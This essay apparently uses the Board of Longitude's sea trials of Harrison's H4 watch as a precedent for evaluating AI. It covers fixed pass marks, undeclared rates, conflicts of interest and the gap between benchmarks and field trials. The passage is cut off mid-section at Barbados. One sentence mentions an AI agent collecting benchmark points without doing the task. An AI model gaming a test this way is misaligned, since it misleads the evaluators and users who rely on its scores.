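# The Longitude Prize Sea Trials as a Precedent for Testing AI in Real Conditions

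## The longitude problem, the 1714 Act and the AI benchmark

The longitude sea trials were two Atlantic voyages, to Jamaica in 1761-62 and to Barbados in 1764, on which Britain's Board of Longitude tested a watch that the clockmaker John Harrison had finished in 1759. Historians call the watch H4 because it was Harrison's fourth marine timekeeper. He built it so that a navigator far from land could work out the ship's longitude, its position east or west. The Board consisted of the commissioners named under an Act of 1714 to judge, fund and reward methods of finding longitude at sea. In the same Act, Parliament set the largest error that could qualify for a reward. It did so 47 years before H4 first sailed, and Harrison had no part in choosing the limit.

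AI developers mostly measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let anyone compare systems under standard conditions. A benchmark is more like a test on a workshop bench than a trial at sea. Developers and the people who have to decide whether to rely on AI disagree about how much a good score tells them. The longitude trials are a useful precedent because historians know how they turned out, including the parts that went badly.

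### Longitude as a difference in time

Latitude is easier to find than longitude. Nielbock and Müller (2017) explain in *Britannia Rule the Waves* that the height of the celestial pole above the horizon equals the observer's latitude. A sailor in the northern hemisphere can therefore get a close estimate of latitude by measuring the angle of the Pole Star above the horizon. Nothing in the sky indicates longitude as conveniently, because the Earth's rotation carries the Sun over every place on a given latitude at the same height but at different times.

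The moment is enough, though. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, which is 15 degrees an hour, or one degree every four minutes. Noon one degree west of Portsmouth comes four minutes after noon at Portsmouth. A navigator who knows the local time, and knows what time it is at that instant in the home port, needs only a subtraction and a multiplication:

longitude difference in degrees = 15 × time difference in hours

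Suppose it is noon on board, with the Sun at its highest, and a watch set to Greenwich time shows four in the afternoon. The ship is four hours behind Greenwich, which at 15 degrees per hour puts it at 60 degrees west, roughly the longitude of Barbados. At the equator, where one degree of longitude is 60 geographical miles, every four seconds of error in the watch shifts the ship's calculated position by one mile.

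The hard part of finding longitude at sea was knowing the time at home, because clockmakers before Harrison could not build a clock that kept it across an ocean. Local time was easier to find. Harrison wrote in his 1767 polemic *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* that a navigator could get it from a few minutes' sight of the Sun on any morning or afternoon, provided the Sun was at least ten degrees up and noon at least an hour away. Without the time at home, most navigators fell back on dead reckoning, plotting the ship's course from its compass heading and measured speed. Currents and wind could push the ship far from the plotted line without anyone noticing.

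Astronomers hoped to use the sky as a clock. Observatories could publish the times of eclipses and the positions of Jupiter's moons in advance, but sailors found them hard to observe from a rolling deck. The most promising scheme was the method of lunar distances, which became H4's chief rival. The navigator measures the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, then looks up in a table the Greenwich time at which the Moon stands at that angle. The Moon takes nearly a month to go once round the sky, so a small error in the angle causes a large error in longitude. Harrison pointed out that an error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) puts the longitude wrong by half a degree. He had an interest in discrediting the method, but his arithmetic is about right.

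A clock used to find longitude can run fast or slow, as long as it gains or loses the same amount every day. Clockmakers call this daily gain or loss the clock's rate, and a navigator who knows the rate can correct for it. A watch that gains ten seconds a day will be seven minutes fast after six weeks, about the length of a passage to the West Indies. A navigator who uses the uncorrected time will misplace the ship by 105 miles, but subtracting the seven minutes removes that error.

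A change in the watch's rate puts the longitude out. If the same watch gains thirteen seconds a day at sea while the navigator still allows for ten, the error after six weeks is 126 seconds, or a little over 31 miles. In any trial, somebody has to declare the rate before the ship leaves, because a rate worked out afterwards from the known longitude of the harbour would make any watch look perfect on arrival, however badly it had kept time on the way.

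### What Parliament offered in 1714

Popular histories usually start in 1707, when a fleet under Sir Cloudesley Shovell ran onto the rocks of the Isles of Scilly and well over a thousand men died. Nielbock and Müller give this as the probable reason for the Act. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, instead credits a public campaign by William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, who had a scheme of their own. She says they may have been the only people at the time to blame the wreck on poor longitude, and that they were mistaken. Baker's account is safer to rely on because she was working on the history of the Board, while Nielbock and Müller were preparing a classroom exercise.

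Thomas Axe, a parish clerk in Devon, offered a reward for finding longitude before Parliament did. *European Longitude Prizes. IV. Thomas Axe's Impossible Terms* (De Grijs, 2021) describes his 1691 will, which left £1,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. Axe wanted a method that ship's masters "of the meanest capacity" could use, and he required sworn statements from at least twenty masters who had tried it on long voyages. Nobody ever collected the money. De Grijs thinks it likely that the half-degree limit and the demand for sea trials passed at least partly from Axe's terms into the Act, though he concedes that nobody can confirm a direct influence. He also credits Axe with the idea of three levels of reward, but this is harder to accept because the will has one sum and one limit.

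Parliament passed the Act in July 1714. The preamble, which appears in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*, described several existing methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". Parliament therefore wanted to pay for a method that worked on a ship.

Parliament offered graded rewards, not the single "Longitude Prize" people now speak of. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* reproduces the operative clause, which sets three levels by distance. The table adds what each level means for a clock, and its last column gives the uncorrected daily error that would use up the whole allowance in a six-week passage.

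| Reward | Largest error in geographical miles | In degrees | In clock time | Daily error over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 | 1 | 4 min | 5.7 s |
| £15,000 | 40 | 2/3 | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s |
| £20,000 | 30 | 1/2 | 2 min | 2.9 s |

Baker explains that half the reward was due when the Commissioners agreed that a method could make ships safer within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest. The other half depended on a successful voyage to the West Indies. The Commissioners could also give smaller sums for methods that missed all three limits but were still "of considerable Use to the Publick". Unlike Axe, Parliament also provided money for experiments. Any five Commissioners who found a proposal promising could release funds for trials, up to £2,000 in total. After a trial, a majority of the Commissioners had to decide whether the method was "Practicable, and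 to what Degree of Exactness".

A pass mark is the result, fixed before a trial, that counts as success. Parliament's three limits are very good pass marks. They are numerical, and they apply to an error that mattered to the people who would use the method, since being wrong by about thirty miles could decide whether a ship sighted a coast in good time or reached it at night. Parliament also set them long before there was a watch to test.

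The rest of the wording was looser. Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* gives the Act's general requirement as a method "practicable and useful at sea", which can't be measured like a distance on a chart. The phrase leaves open whether one good voyage makes a method practicable, and whether a watch counts if only one man in England can make it. Baker notes that the stated aims of the rewards and the stated requirements for them could conflict. The conflict did no harm until H4 came back from Barbados within the tightest limit, and then Harrison and the Commissioners fought over it for years. Harrison held that the voyage settled everything, and asked why Parliament had specified a trial if the Commissioners could add more as they pleased. His question was fair, but one voyage with one watch is weak evidence that navigators in general can find their longitude,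 and the Commissioners had a duty to the public purse as well as to Harrison.

### What a benchmark measures and what a field trial adds

To make a benchmark, researchers collect many tasks with known answers, decide how to score responses, and try to keep the test items out of the data on which developers train their models. Everyone then runs their own system on the same items, and the result is usually a percentage. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image recognition, consists of photographs, each with a label such as a breed of dog, and a model scores a point when it picks the right label. MMLU, a benchmark for language models, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. The stored answers are the reference values, the independently established right answers against which researchers judge a result. On an Atlantic voyage, the reference value was the true longitude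 of the destination harbour, which somebody had to establish without using the method being tested.

A benchmark is cheap and quick to run. Two laboratories on different continents can use the same one and compare results the same afternoon. It also provides thousands of answers to average, whereas a six-week voyage provides only one arrival.

A field trial tests a system in the setting, and with the people, for which it is meant. For a watch, that means salt air, changing temperatures, a moving ship and a navigator with other duties. For an AI system, it might mean a patient who leaves out the one symptom that matters, or a software project with undocumented conventions. Benchmark makers tend to remove such conditions because they make scoring difficult. But field trials are slow and expensive, cover few cases, and are hard for others to repeat. They also depend on trust in whoever keeps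 the record, so a good trial has an independent observer, someone who watches or scores it and gains nothing from the result.

This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A model that answers medical exam questions correctly has not thereby been shown to give sound advice to ill people. Giving such advice is a different "construct", in the language of psychological testing. A developer who claims that the model can do it needs separate evidence, because even an accurate exam score may be no evidence for that claim.

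Field trials are better at measuring what they are meant to measure because the test resembles the use, but they can still fall short. A landfall within thirty miles shows that one watch kept time on one route in one season. Whether the watch is "practicable and useful at sea" depends on much more, including how it behaves in cold weather, what it costs, and whether other workmen can copy it. Harrison and the Commissioners were in effect disagreeing about what psychologists, two centuries later, called construct validity.

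### Scores that guide and scores that certify

Some critics talk as if benchmarks were worthless. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, argues that the two sides of this dispute are talking about different uses of the same score. A team building a model wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, and a rough score is enough to show the direction of change. A regulator or a hospital wants to know whether the system is good enough to use on people, so the level of the score has to mean something. Koyejo calls the first use a compass and the second a certificate. Michael Scriven made the same distinction in 1967, when he separated formative evaluation, which helps to improve a thing, from summative evaluation, which judges whether it works.

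Practitioners seem to make the same distinction without using the terms. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academics were satisfied with using them to track research progress, but people in product and policy work often judged the scores inadequate for substantive decisions, even when they had built the benchmark in-house for their own task.

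The strongest evidence that benchmark scores can guide a choice between models dates from 2019, when Recht and colleagues made fresh test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures, and ran existing image classifiers on them. Accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a drop that would take a classifier from 76 percent to between 62 and 65. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed. The old scores were therefore generally a good guide to which of two classifiers was better, but they overstated the accuracy a customer could expect on new pictures.

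This result does not automatically carry over to present systems. The new pictures were somewhat harder, but they came from the same kind of task as the old ones, and nobody tested the classifiers in a factory or a clinic. Koyejo treats the result only as proof that a ranking can survive a change of test. Rankings go wrong when some developers train harder toward the test than others, or when an AI agent finds a way to collect the points without doing the task. They also stop being informative once every leading model scores near the top. By a 2026 estimate that Koyejo cites, close to half of the widely used benchmarks no longer separate the best models.

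A developer misled by a benchmark while building a system loses a training run, but when a benchmark wrongly certifies a system, the harm falls on users who had no say in how it was tested. A company that doubts a score can try the product on its own staff first, as Koyejo observes. A regulator usually has to decide on evidence that exists before release, and has to expect developers to aim at whatever threshold it writes into a rule. Tests rigorous enough for certification exist for medical devices and aircraft, but nobody has yet built one for general-purpose AI.

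Parliament's limits of 1714 were a certificate in this sense. With only a ranking of ten sea clocks, the Commissioners could have chosen the best one to buy, but it might still have been too inaccurate to steer by safely.

The outlook for AI benchmarks as certificates is not encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. This is consistent with the ImageNet retest, because Recht and colleagues found that the order of the models held from one test to another, whereas the evaluation gap is between tests and real use. But a hospital or a software team can't learn from a general warning how wide the gap is for their own task. Somebody has to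 try the system on that task and measure the results. Does a realistic trial, with a pass mark fixed beforehand, expose failures that did not show up in the benchmark scores?

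## The voyage to Jamaica, 1761-62

### The first sea clock goes to Lisbon

Before his first sea clock, which historians call H1, left England, Harrison had tested it successfully in a barge on the Humber, and five Fellows of the Royal Society had signed a certificate in its favour. In May 1736 the Admiralty sent him and the clock to Lisbon in HMS Centurion. *The Marine Chronometer* (Gould, 1923) prints a letter from the ship's captain, George Procter, who liked Harrison but feared that he had "attempted Impossibilities". Procter died soon after the ship reached Lisbon. If he wrote a report on the clock, it has not survived.

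Harrison came home in HMS Orford. As the ship neared England, its master, Roger Wills, thought the first land he saw was the Start, a headland in Devon. Harrison correctly said it was the Lizard, in Cornwall. Wills then gave him a certificate admitting that the ship was 1 degree 26 minutes further west than his own reckoning. Gould gives this error as 90 miles, but a degree of longitude is much shorter at England's latitude than at the equator, so the true distance is about 55 miles. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* gives a similar figure of 60 miles.

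The certificate covered only the voyage home, which went well. According to History Today's *Longitude*, documents found much later show that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far larger than the Act would have allowed, and that nobody reported this at the time. Royal Museums Greenwich says the clock ran badly at the start of the outward voyage but more reliably by Lisbon. Both accounts can be true, since an error built up in the first few days would remain after the clock settled down. A week at sea had exposed a fault that the barge trial and the five Fellows had missed. In June 1737 the Commissioners voted Harrison £500 to build a second clock.

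### Four locks and no new longitude

Harrison never sent the second clock to sea, and he worked on the third until the late 1750s. In March 1761 he told the Board that H4 ran as well as the third clock and asked for a sea trial of both. He was 67, so his son William was to go in his place, and the Board gave £250 to equip William for the voyage. William took the third clock to Portsmouth in April and waited there for months because the Navy needed the chosen ship elsewhere. By the time HMS Deptford became available in October, his father had decided to rely on H4 alone.

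The delay also damaged the trial. The original plan was to measure Jamaica's longitude again by observing Jupiter's moons, which would have given a reliable reference value. Gould explains that by October it was too late in the season, so the organisers settled for the existing figure.

They took more care over the watch itself. H4 travelled in a case with four locks. William Harrison held one key, and the others went to Captain Dudley Digges, his first lieutenant, and William Lyttelton, the governor of Jamaica, who was sailing as a passenger. All four men were supposed to be present whenever anyone opened the case, even to wind the watch. In practice they were less strict, and after the voyage the three officials certified only that Harrison had never had access to H4 without at least one of them there. This was probably adequate, because one attentive witness is enough to stop a man from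 moving the hands.

Even with the locks, the trial still depended on William. H4 had no gimbals, the pivoted rings that keep an instrument level on a rolling ship. It lay on a cushion, and William adjusted its position to suit the ship's angle. The trial therefore tested the watch together with an expert attendant, whom few ships would have had.

### Setting the watch by the Sun

Before sailing, someone had to set H4 to Portsmouth time and find its rate. The method was equal altitudes. The Sun is highest at noon and passes through any lower height twice, about as long before noon as after it. The observer notes the time on the watch when the Sun reaches some height in the morning and again when it returns to that height in the afternoon. Noon falls halfway between. If the watch shows 9:02 in the morning and 2:54 in the afternoon, the midpoint is 11:58, and the watch is two minutes behind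 the Sun. The observer makes a small correction for the Sun's movement north or south during the day, and a larger one for the difference between sundial time and clock time.

The method's great advantage is that the observer doesn't need to know the height. The instrument only has to be at the same angle both times, so a badly engraved scale doesn't cause an error.

Ocean Navigator, a magazine for offshore sailors, follows an account in which William Harrison set the watch, H4, himself. HPDST's *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica* (1966), an extract from a biography of Harrison, instead names a Mr Robertson as the person who set it, on 7 November 1761. Two sets of equal altitudes taken nine days apart at Portsmouth showed that H4 had lost 24 seconds, or 2⅔ seconds a day, and the result of the voyage came to depend on this rate.

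### The landfall at Madeira

The Deptford left Portsmouth with a convoy on 18 November, called at Portland and Plymouth, and then steered for Madeira. Nine days after the ship lost sight of land, its dead reckoning gave a longitude of 13 degrees 50 minutes west. H4 gave 15 degrees 19 minutes, a difference of about 75 miles at that latitude. Digges preferred the dead reckoning and offered William odds of five to one that the watch was wrong. William insisted that they would sight land the next day if they held their course, provided the chart placed Madeira correctly.

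Digges held the course, and at six the next morning they sighted Porto Santo, the north-eastern island of the Madeira group. The crew had particular reason to be pleased, because they had thrown more than a thousand gallons of bad beer into the sea two days earlier and were now drinking water. HMS Beaver had left for Madeira ten days before them but arrived three days after them, because its navigators had made the same mistake as Digges. Digges asked to buy the first timekeeper that the Harrisons put on sale.

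William's prediction of the Madeira landfall is the best evidence from the whole voyage. He made it before anyone knew the answer, against the dead reckoning that sailors actually used, and to a captain who was ready to bet against him. The landfall did not test the watch's rate, though. A loss of 2⅔ seconds a day adds up to roughly 83 seconds after about a month, or some 17 miles at Madeira's latitude. William would have been much closer than the dead reckoning whether or not he allowed for that loss.

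### Where the 5.1 seconds came from

The ship reached Port Royal on 19 January 1762, according to Ocean Navigator. A few days later William Harrison and John Robison, an astronomer who had travelled with him, took equal altitudes there to find the local time. By adding the accepted difference in longitude from Portsmouth, converted into time, they could calculate the time at Portsmouth and compare it with H4's reading.

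H4 lost more than three and a half minutes in nearly twelve weeks. Histories usually report that it was 5.1 seconds slow, which is the figure left after most of that loss is subtracted. Guinness World Records' *First sea clock* still says the watch lost "just five seconds in six weeks".

Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives the interval as 81 days and 5 hours. Ocean Navigator treats this as the length of the passage, but the passage took only 62 days. The clock on the trial started when Robertson set the watch on 7 November, so the interval also includes eleven days before the ship sailed and about a week in Jamaica. The sum runs as follows:

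daily rate = 24 s ÷ 9 = 2.67 s lost per day

allowance = 2.67 s × 81.2 days = 216.5 s, or 3 min 36.5 s

loss found at Port Royal = 221.6 s, or about 3 min 42 s

error left = 221.6 s − 216.5 s = 5.1 s slow

(The watch had also been three seconds out when the trial began, and the calculation removes those separately.)

The Act's tightest limit was 30 miles, or two minutes of clock time at the equator. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so 30 miles spans slightly more longitude at Port Royal, about 18 degrees north, than at the equator. Dividing 120 seconds by the cosine of 18 degrees gives 126 seconds, or 2 minutes 6 seconds. Ocean Navigator uses two minutes, which ignores the latitude. The HPDST extract has 1 minute 54 seconds, which is what multiplying by the cosine instead of dividing would give.

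H4's uncorrected loss of 3 minutes 42 seconds is well outside all three versions of the limit. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed rate.

| Assumed loss per day | Allowance over the trial | Error left at Port Royal | Distance | Within 30 miles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 222 s slow | 53 miles | No |
| 1.0 s | 81 s | 140 s slow | 33 miles | No |
| 1.2 s | 97 s | 124 s slow | 30 miles | Just |
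| 2.67 s | 216.5 s | 5.1 s slow | 1 mile | Yes |
| 4.2 s | 341 s | 119 s fast | 28 miles | Yes |
| 5.0 s | 406 s | 184 s fast | 44 miles | No |

Any rate of loss between about 1.2 and 4.3 seconds a day would have given a pass. This helps Harrison's case, because the observers at Portsmouth would have had to mismeasure the nine-day loss by more than 13 seconds to turn a corrected pass into a failure. Even without correction, the error of 53 miles was within the 60-mile limit for the £10,000 reward.

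The figure of 5.1 seconds is much less certain than the finding that the watch passed. The trial lasted nine times as long as the rating at Portsmouth, so any error in the rating was multiplied by nine at Port Royal. An error of little more than half a second in the nine-day loss would account for the entire 5.1 seconds. The observers also measured only the total loss, so nobody knew how much it varied from day to day. Nor did anyone have grounds for assuming that a rate found in an English autumn would hold in the tropics.

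The return voyage suggests that H4's rate did not hold. William brought the watch home in the sloop Merlin through very rough weather, and at one point had to move it to the poop, the only dry place on board, where it took several violent shocks. Gould puts the total error over the five months at 1 minute 53½ seconds, evidently after allowing for rate, because H4 had already lost nearly twice that much by Port Royal. Almost all of the error built up on the way home, which means that the watch's rate had shifted by more than a second a day on average. A shift of that size on the outward voyage would have used up most of the permitted error, so H4, though a very good watch, also had some luck on the way to Jamaica.

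### A rate that nobody had declared

Before the ship sailed, neither of the Harrisons told the officials H4's rate. Ocean Navigator reports that the figure used for the correction, 2.66 seconds a day, first became public in 1763, a year after the result was in. It appeared in *An account of the proceedings*, an anonymous pamphlet in favour of Harrison's claim. One library catalogue lists Harrison as the author, but Gould and Ocean Navigator attribute the pamphlet to James Short, an astronomer and telescope maker who was Harrison's friend and champion.

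Some popular accounts leave this out. The Captain Cook Society's *solving the problem of longitude* calls the allowance "predetermined", and even Gould, in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century*, an article reprinted in 1995, refers to a "declared rate". Gould is more careful in his book, where he writes only that William had determined the rate at Portsmouth from nine days of observations, which William could have done without telling anyone.

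If H4 had lost ten minutes on the way to Jamaica, choosing a rate of 7.4 seconds a day afterwards would have removed the whole error. Short did not have quite that much freedom, because he was using observations made before the voyage. But the Board had to take the word of the Harrisons' side on which observations counted and how to use them. A sealed note stating the rate, left at the Admiralty in November 1761 before the voyage, would have easily settled the point.

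Jonathan Betts, a curator of horology at the National Maritime Museum, told Ocean Navigator that the trial was "next to useless" without a rate. That is a fair judgment of the trial as a test of whether H4 met Parliament's limit, but it is too harsh on the voyage as a whole. The landfall at Madeira needed no exact rate, and it showed that a navigator was better off with H4 than without it.

### Jamaica's uncertain place on the map

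The other weak point was the reference longitude for Jamaica, because the organisers had settled for an existing figure. Ocean Navigator compared the longitudes in print at the time with the modern one. A London chart of 1762 placed Port Royal too far east by the equivalent of 60 seconds of time, although its maker called the position "observed". Two seamen's manuals were out by 52 seconds, and a third manual was out by 32 seconds.

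Short got a better result by using a transit of Mercury, the planet's passage across the face of the Sun, which astronomers had timed in both London and Jamaica. His longitude for Port Royal was still off by 22 seconds of time, but part of that error cancelled when he subtracted the longitude of Portsmouth. He used a difference in longitude of 75 degrees 42.8 minutes, and the modern figure is 75 degrees 45 minutes. The discrepancy equals about nine seconds of time and means the watch was slower than he thought, so H4's error at Port Royal rises from 5.1 seconds to about 14.

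Fourteen seconds is still only a ninth of the error the Act allowed. But the Commissioners could not have known in 1762 that Short's longitude was so close. His figure differed from the London chart's by 38 seconds, about three-tenths of the limit, and the rate was also in doubt.

### The Board's verdict and Harrison's complaint

On 17 August 1762, according to its minutes, the Board of Longitude found that the experiments with the watch had "not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea" and resolved on a second voyage to the West Indies. It also called H4 "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public" and awarded Harrison £2,500. Gould explains that the Board would deduct this sum from any larger reward. He gives two technical reasons for the refusal: the longitude of Jamaica was too uncertain, and the method of finding the watch's rate at Portsmouth was untrustworthy.

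Harrison would not reveal how H4 worked, and Gould records an argument circulating at the time that someone could take a gross of ordinary watches to the West Indies and claim the reward with whichever one happened to be right on arrival. This was unfair to Harrison, because the trick works only if the claimant picks the watch afterwards, and he had named his one watch before the ship sailed. However, he had not settled beforehand which rate to apply to it, so the objection has some force on that point.

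One of the Board's objections was weaker. In a footnote to his 1767 pamphlet, Harrison recalls that two Commissioners, both noted astronomers, rejected the Portsmouth observations because somebody had moved the instrument between the morning and the afternoon. He thought this showed that they did not understand equal altitudes. He was right in principle, because moving the instrument a few yards makes no difference if it is levelled again and set to the same angle. But levelling is delicate. At Portsmouth in November, a tilt of one minute of arc would shift the calculated noon by four or five seconds. Such an error in one of the two sets of observations would alter the result at Port Royal by about 40 seconds. This was a good reason to distrust the 5.1-second result, but it would have taken a tilt of nearly three minutes of arc to turn the pass into a failure.

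Harrison had a stronger complaint about how the Board reached its decision. £20,000 depended on the calculation, so he asked to name someone to check it. The Board refused and appointed three men itself. He believed they had reported against him and asked for a copy of their work, but the Board refused that too. He saw the papers only three years later, when the House of Commons had them produced. By his account, two of the three computations proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

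Harrison's account is our only source for what the papers contained, and he wrote it in anger. The minutes confirm that the Board had referred the matter to a group of gentlemen, but they differ from Harrison on the verdict. He wrote that the Board had declared the watch outside the limits, whereas the minutes record that the Commissioners found the evidence insufficient. The minutes may also be unreliable. Baker, in an introduction to the papers of the Board of Longitude, warns that they are neither complete nor entirely accurate, and that clerks made mistakes when copying them.

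If Harrison described the three computations correctly, they fit the Board's verdict fairly well. A competent man with no declared rate for H4 and a doubtful longitude for Jamaica ought to have reported that he could not reach a conclusion, and apparently two of them did. The Commissioners were right to withhold the £20,000 on this evidence, but they should have shown Harrison the working, since his claim depended on it. They also had little right to blame him for the longitude of Jamaica, because the trial had gone ahead on the accepted figure. If they had shown him the calculations in 1762, he could have seen that the trouble was mostly the lack of a rate and a reliable longitude, and that he could supply the rate himself. Before H4 sailed again in 1764, William sent the Admiralty a written statement of its rate.

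## The voyage to Barbados, 1763-64

The Board planned the second voyage to settle the two numbers that had spoiled the first, the watch's rate and the longitude of the port. It wanted astronomers to measure the destination's longitude afresh, and it wanted H4 to spend time at Greenwich before sailing so that someone other than the Harrisons could find its rate. John Harrison agreed, provided he first had four or five months to alter the watch, but he later changed his mind. Gould quotes him as refusing to let H4 out of his hands until he had "reaped some advantage from it". The two sides instead agreed that, before the ship left, the Harrisons would send the Secretary of the Admiralty a sealed paper stating the rate.

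The Board also used the voyage to test two other ways of finding longitude. One used lunar distances and the latest tables of the Moon's motion by the German astronomer Tobias Mayer, and the other depended on a special chair.

### A chair and the Moon on the Princess Louisa

The Board chose Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, assistant to the Astronomer Royal, as its astronomers. Maskelyne had gone to St Helena in 1761 to watch Venus cross the Sun, but clouds hid it. He practised the lunar-distance method at sea, and in 1763 he published *The British Mariner's Guide* to teach it to sailors. The original destination was Jamaica again, but Maskelyne refused because of his health, and Harrison agreed to Barbados instead. According to Baker's notes on Maskelyne's *Log book of voyage to Barbados*, he went as a naval chaplain, with £300 and his expenses.

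Christopher Irwin, an Irish inventor, sailed with them and brought two of his marine chairs. He meant the chair to hold an observer steady enough to time when Jupiter's moons vanished into the planet's shadow, a method of finding longitude that is sound in principle. Lord Howe, a naval officer, had given the chair a good report, and the Board gave Irwin £500 on 17 August 1762, the day it turned down the result from Jamaica.

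The Princess Louisa sailed on 23 September 1763 and reached Barbados on 7 November. In a letter to his brother, quoted by Royal Museums Greenwich (2013), Maskelyne wrote that the chair "proves a mere bauble". The catalogue entry for the *Draft letter from Maskelyne to the Board of Longitude* (1763) records that he could not observe the eclipses of Jupiter's moons from either chair. He concluded that nobody would ever find longitude at sea this way, because it requires a telescope far too powerful for a moving ship. One of the telescopes he later used on land magnified 170 times. At that power, shaking the tube by a tenth of a degree moves the image by 17 degrees, so a chair would have to remove almost every tremor as well as the slow roll of the ship.

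Maskelyne preferred a rival method and seems to have tried the chair only a few times, so his verdict alone is weak evidence against it. But Green agreed with him, and the objection about magnification applies to any chair, however well made. Howe's good opinion had been enough to win Irwin £500, but the astronomers, who needed to time an eclipse, rejected the chair after one ocean crossing.

Maskelyne was much happier with the lunar-distance method. He and Green took many lunar distances on the way out, and he later claimed that his last one put the ship within half a degree of its true longitude. Half a degree at Barbados is about 29 miles, just inside Parliament's tightest limit. To be that accurate, he had to keep the combined error of the measured angle and the lunar tables to about one minute of arc while observing from a moving deck.

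Maskelyne made the observations, did the calculations and reported the results himself. Harrison alleged, without offering proof, that on both his voyages Maskelyne had done the calculations only after seeing land. The log book has longitudes for 2 November and earlier, at least five days before the ship arrived, but Maskelyne may have calculated them after the dates of the observations. If he had told a sceptical captain a day ahead when they would sight land, as William Harrison did off Madeira in 1761, nobody could have made this accusation.

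Harrison also pointed out how seldom a navigator could use the method. For about six days a month the Moon is too close to the Sun to observe. For another thirteen the navigator has to use a star, which means finding a clear horizon in the dark. That leaves eleven days for measuring between the Moon and the Sun, if the weather is good. Harrison was attacking a competitor, and he was too pessimistic about using stars, but he was right that one good result near Barbados is little evidence of how often a ship could get another. He challenged Maskelyne and Green to say how closely their results had agreed with each other's and with those of Admiral Tyrrell, who was also on board. The spread of those results would have been more informative than the error of Maskelyne's last observation, because a single observation can be right by luck.

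### Jupiter's moons from dry land

Astronomers on land could easily use Jupiter's moons to find longitude. An eclipse of a moon happens at the same instant for everyone who can see it, so the difference between two observers' local times gives the difference in their longitudes. If an eclipse comes at 11:30 at night in Portsmouth and at 7:36 in the evening in Barbados, the places are 3 hours 54 minutes apart, or 58½ degrees. John Bradley, a nephew of the former Astronomer Royal, watched the eclipses from Portsmouth while Maskelyne watched from Barbados.

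Maskelyne's *Astronomical Observations Made at the Island of Barbados* (1764) lists the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, often noting haze, cloud or moonlight. A moon takes some seconds to fade, and observers lose sight of it sooner through a small telescope or a hazy sky. Averaging several eclipses partly cancels the resulting timing errors. Maskelyne started at Willoughby Fort in Bridgetown in November and moved in January to an 18-by-12-foot observatory on a hill outside the town. The longitudes of the two sites differ by only a second of time. One of Maskelyne's telescopes was made by James Short, who had championed Harrison after the Jamaica voyage.

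This was a much better basis than the charts and manuals used to fix Jamaica's longitude in 1762. Maskelyne also did much of the work before the watch arrived. Cambridge Digital Library describes a draft letter that was probably the one he sent to the Board with his observations on 22 December 1763. H4 did not leave Portsmouth until late March 1764, so he could not have adjusted those results to suit the watch.

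### What William Harrison promised

William Harrison declared a separate rate for each temperature, because H4 now ran faster in the cold than in the heat. Heat weakens the spring that controls a watch's balance, which makes the watch lose time. To counter this, John Harrison had built in a brass and steel strip that bends as it warms, shortening the working part of the spring. The Harrisons altered the watch after the Jamaica voyage and had to readjust this compensation, but William explained that they had run out of time to finish.

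| Temperature (Fahrenheit) | Declared rate per day |
|---|---|
| 42° | gains 3 s |
| 52° | gains 2 s |
| 62° | gains 1 s |
| 72° | neither gains nor loses |
| 82° | loses 1 s |

He promised to have the temperature noted every day, but he also wrote that he would "abide by" an average gain of one second a day for the whole voyage. The letter contained two rules, so he could in theory have waited to see which one made the watch look more accurate. The promise to abide by the average mostly prevented this, since a strict judge could have held him to it.

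No independent person had checked either rule. This matters less when a rate is declared in advance, because a wrong rate damages only the case of the man who declared it. The Board had no such protection in 1762, when Harrison's supporters supplied the rate after the result was known.

William Harrison took H4 aboard HMS Tartar in February 1764 and checked it at Portsmouth against a precision clock in a temporary observatory. The ship sailed on 28 March. He again predicted when the crew would sight Madeira and Barbados. The Tartar reached Barbados on 13 May.

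### Maskelyne and the watch

The Board had instructed Maskelyne to find the local time in Barbados by equal altitudes of the Sun and compare it with H4. He had been on the island for six months by then, and Gould writes that he had openly said he thought his own method was better than Harrison's. When William Harrison heard about this, he objected that a competitor should not judge the watch. Sir John Lindsay, captain of the Tartar, supported him.

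As a compromise, Maskelyne and Green observed on alternate days, with the captain and three other people as witnesses. The observations ran from 14 to 17 May, so each man had about two days. Gould says the quarrel upset Maskelyne so much that he could hardly observe during his first set.

Most of this story comes from the Harrisons' journal. Royal Museums Greenwich warns that the journal was probably written later, when relations were much worse, and doubts whether William arranged the alternate days and the witnesses. The Board may have already planned them. The Harrisons had also known long before the voyage that Maskelyne would be the observer, and Baker adds that they knew of his interest in lunar distances.

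The Harrisons did not object before the voyage, which makes William's indignation less convincing. But Maskelyne still had a conflict of interest, because his reputation depended on his own method. The Board could easily have avoided this by having Green test the watch and Maskelyne test the lunar-distance method, since both men were going anyway.

The alternation was probably the more useful of the two safeguards. A witness could confirm what an observer wrote down but couldn't look through the instrument at the same moment. If Maskelyne had given a false local time, it would have disagreed with Green's the next day. To make H4 fail, he would also have had to misstate the time by about 85 seconds, because H4 came out about 38 seconds fast and the limit at that latitude was about 123 seconds. Competent astronomers did not disagree by that much over the time of noon.

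Four witnesses watched the astronomers examine H4. The lunar method had no similar safeguard, and Maskelyne's claim that it was accurate to half a degree depended on his own report.

### How far out was H4?

Historians usually give H4's error at Barbados as 39.2 seconds, after allowing for the declared gain of one second a day. In his 1923 book Gould has 38.4 seconds. He prints the two longitudes behind it, though by a slip he calls the island Jamaica:

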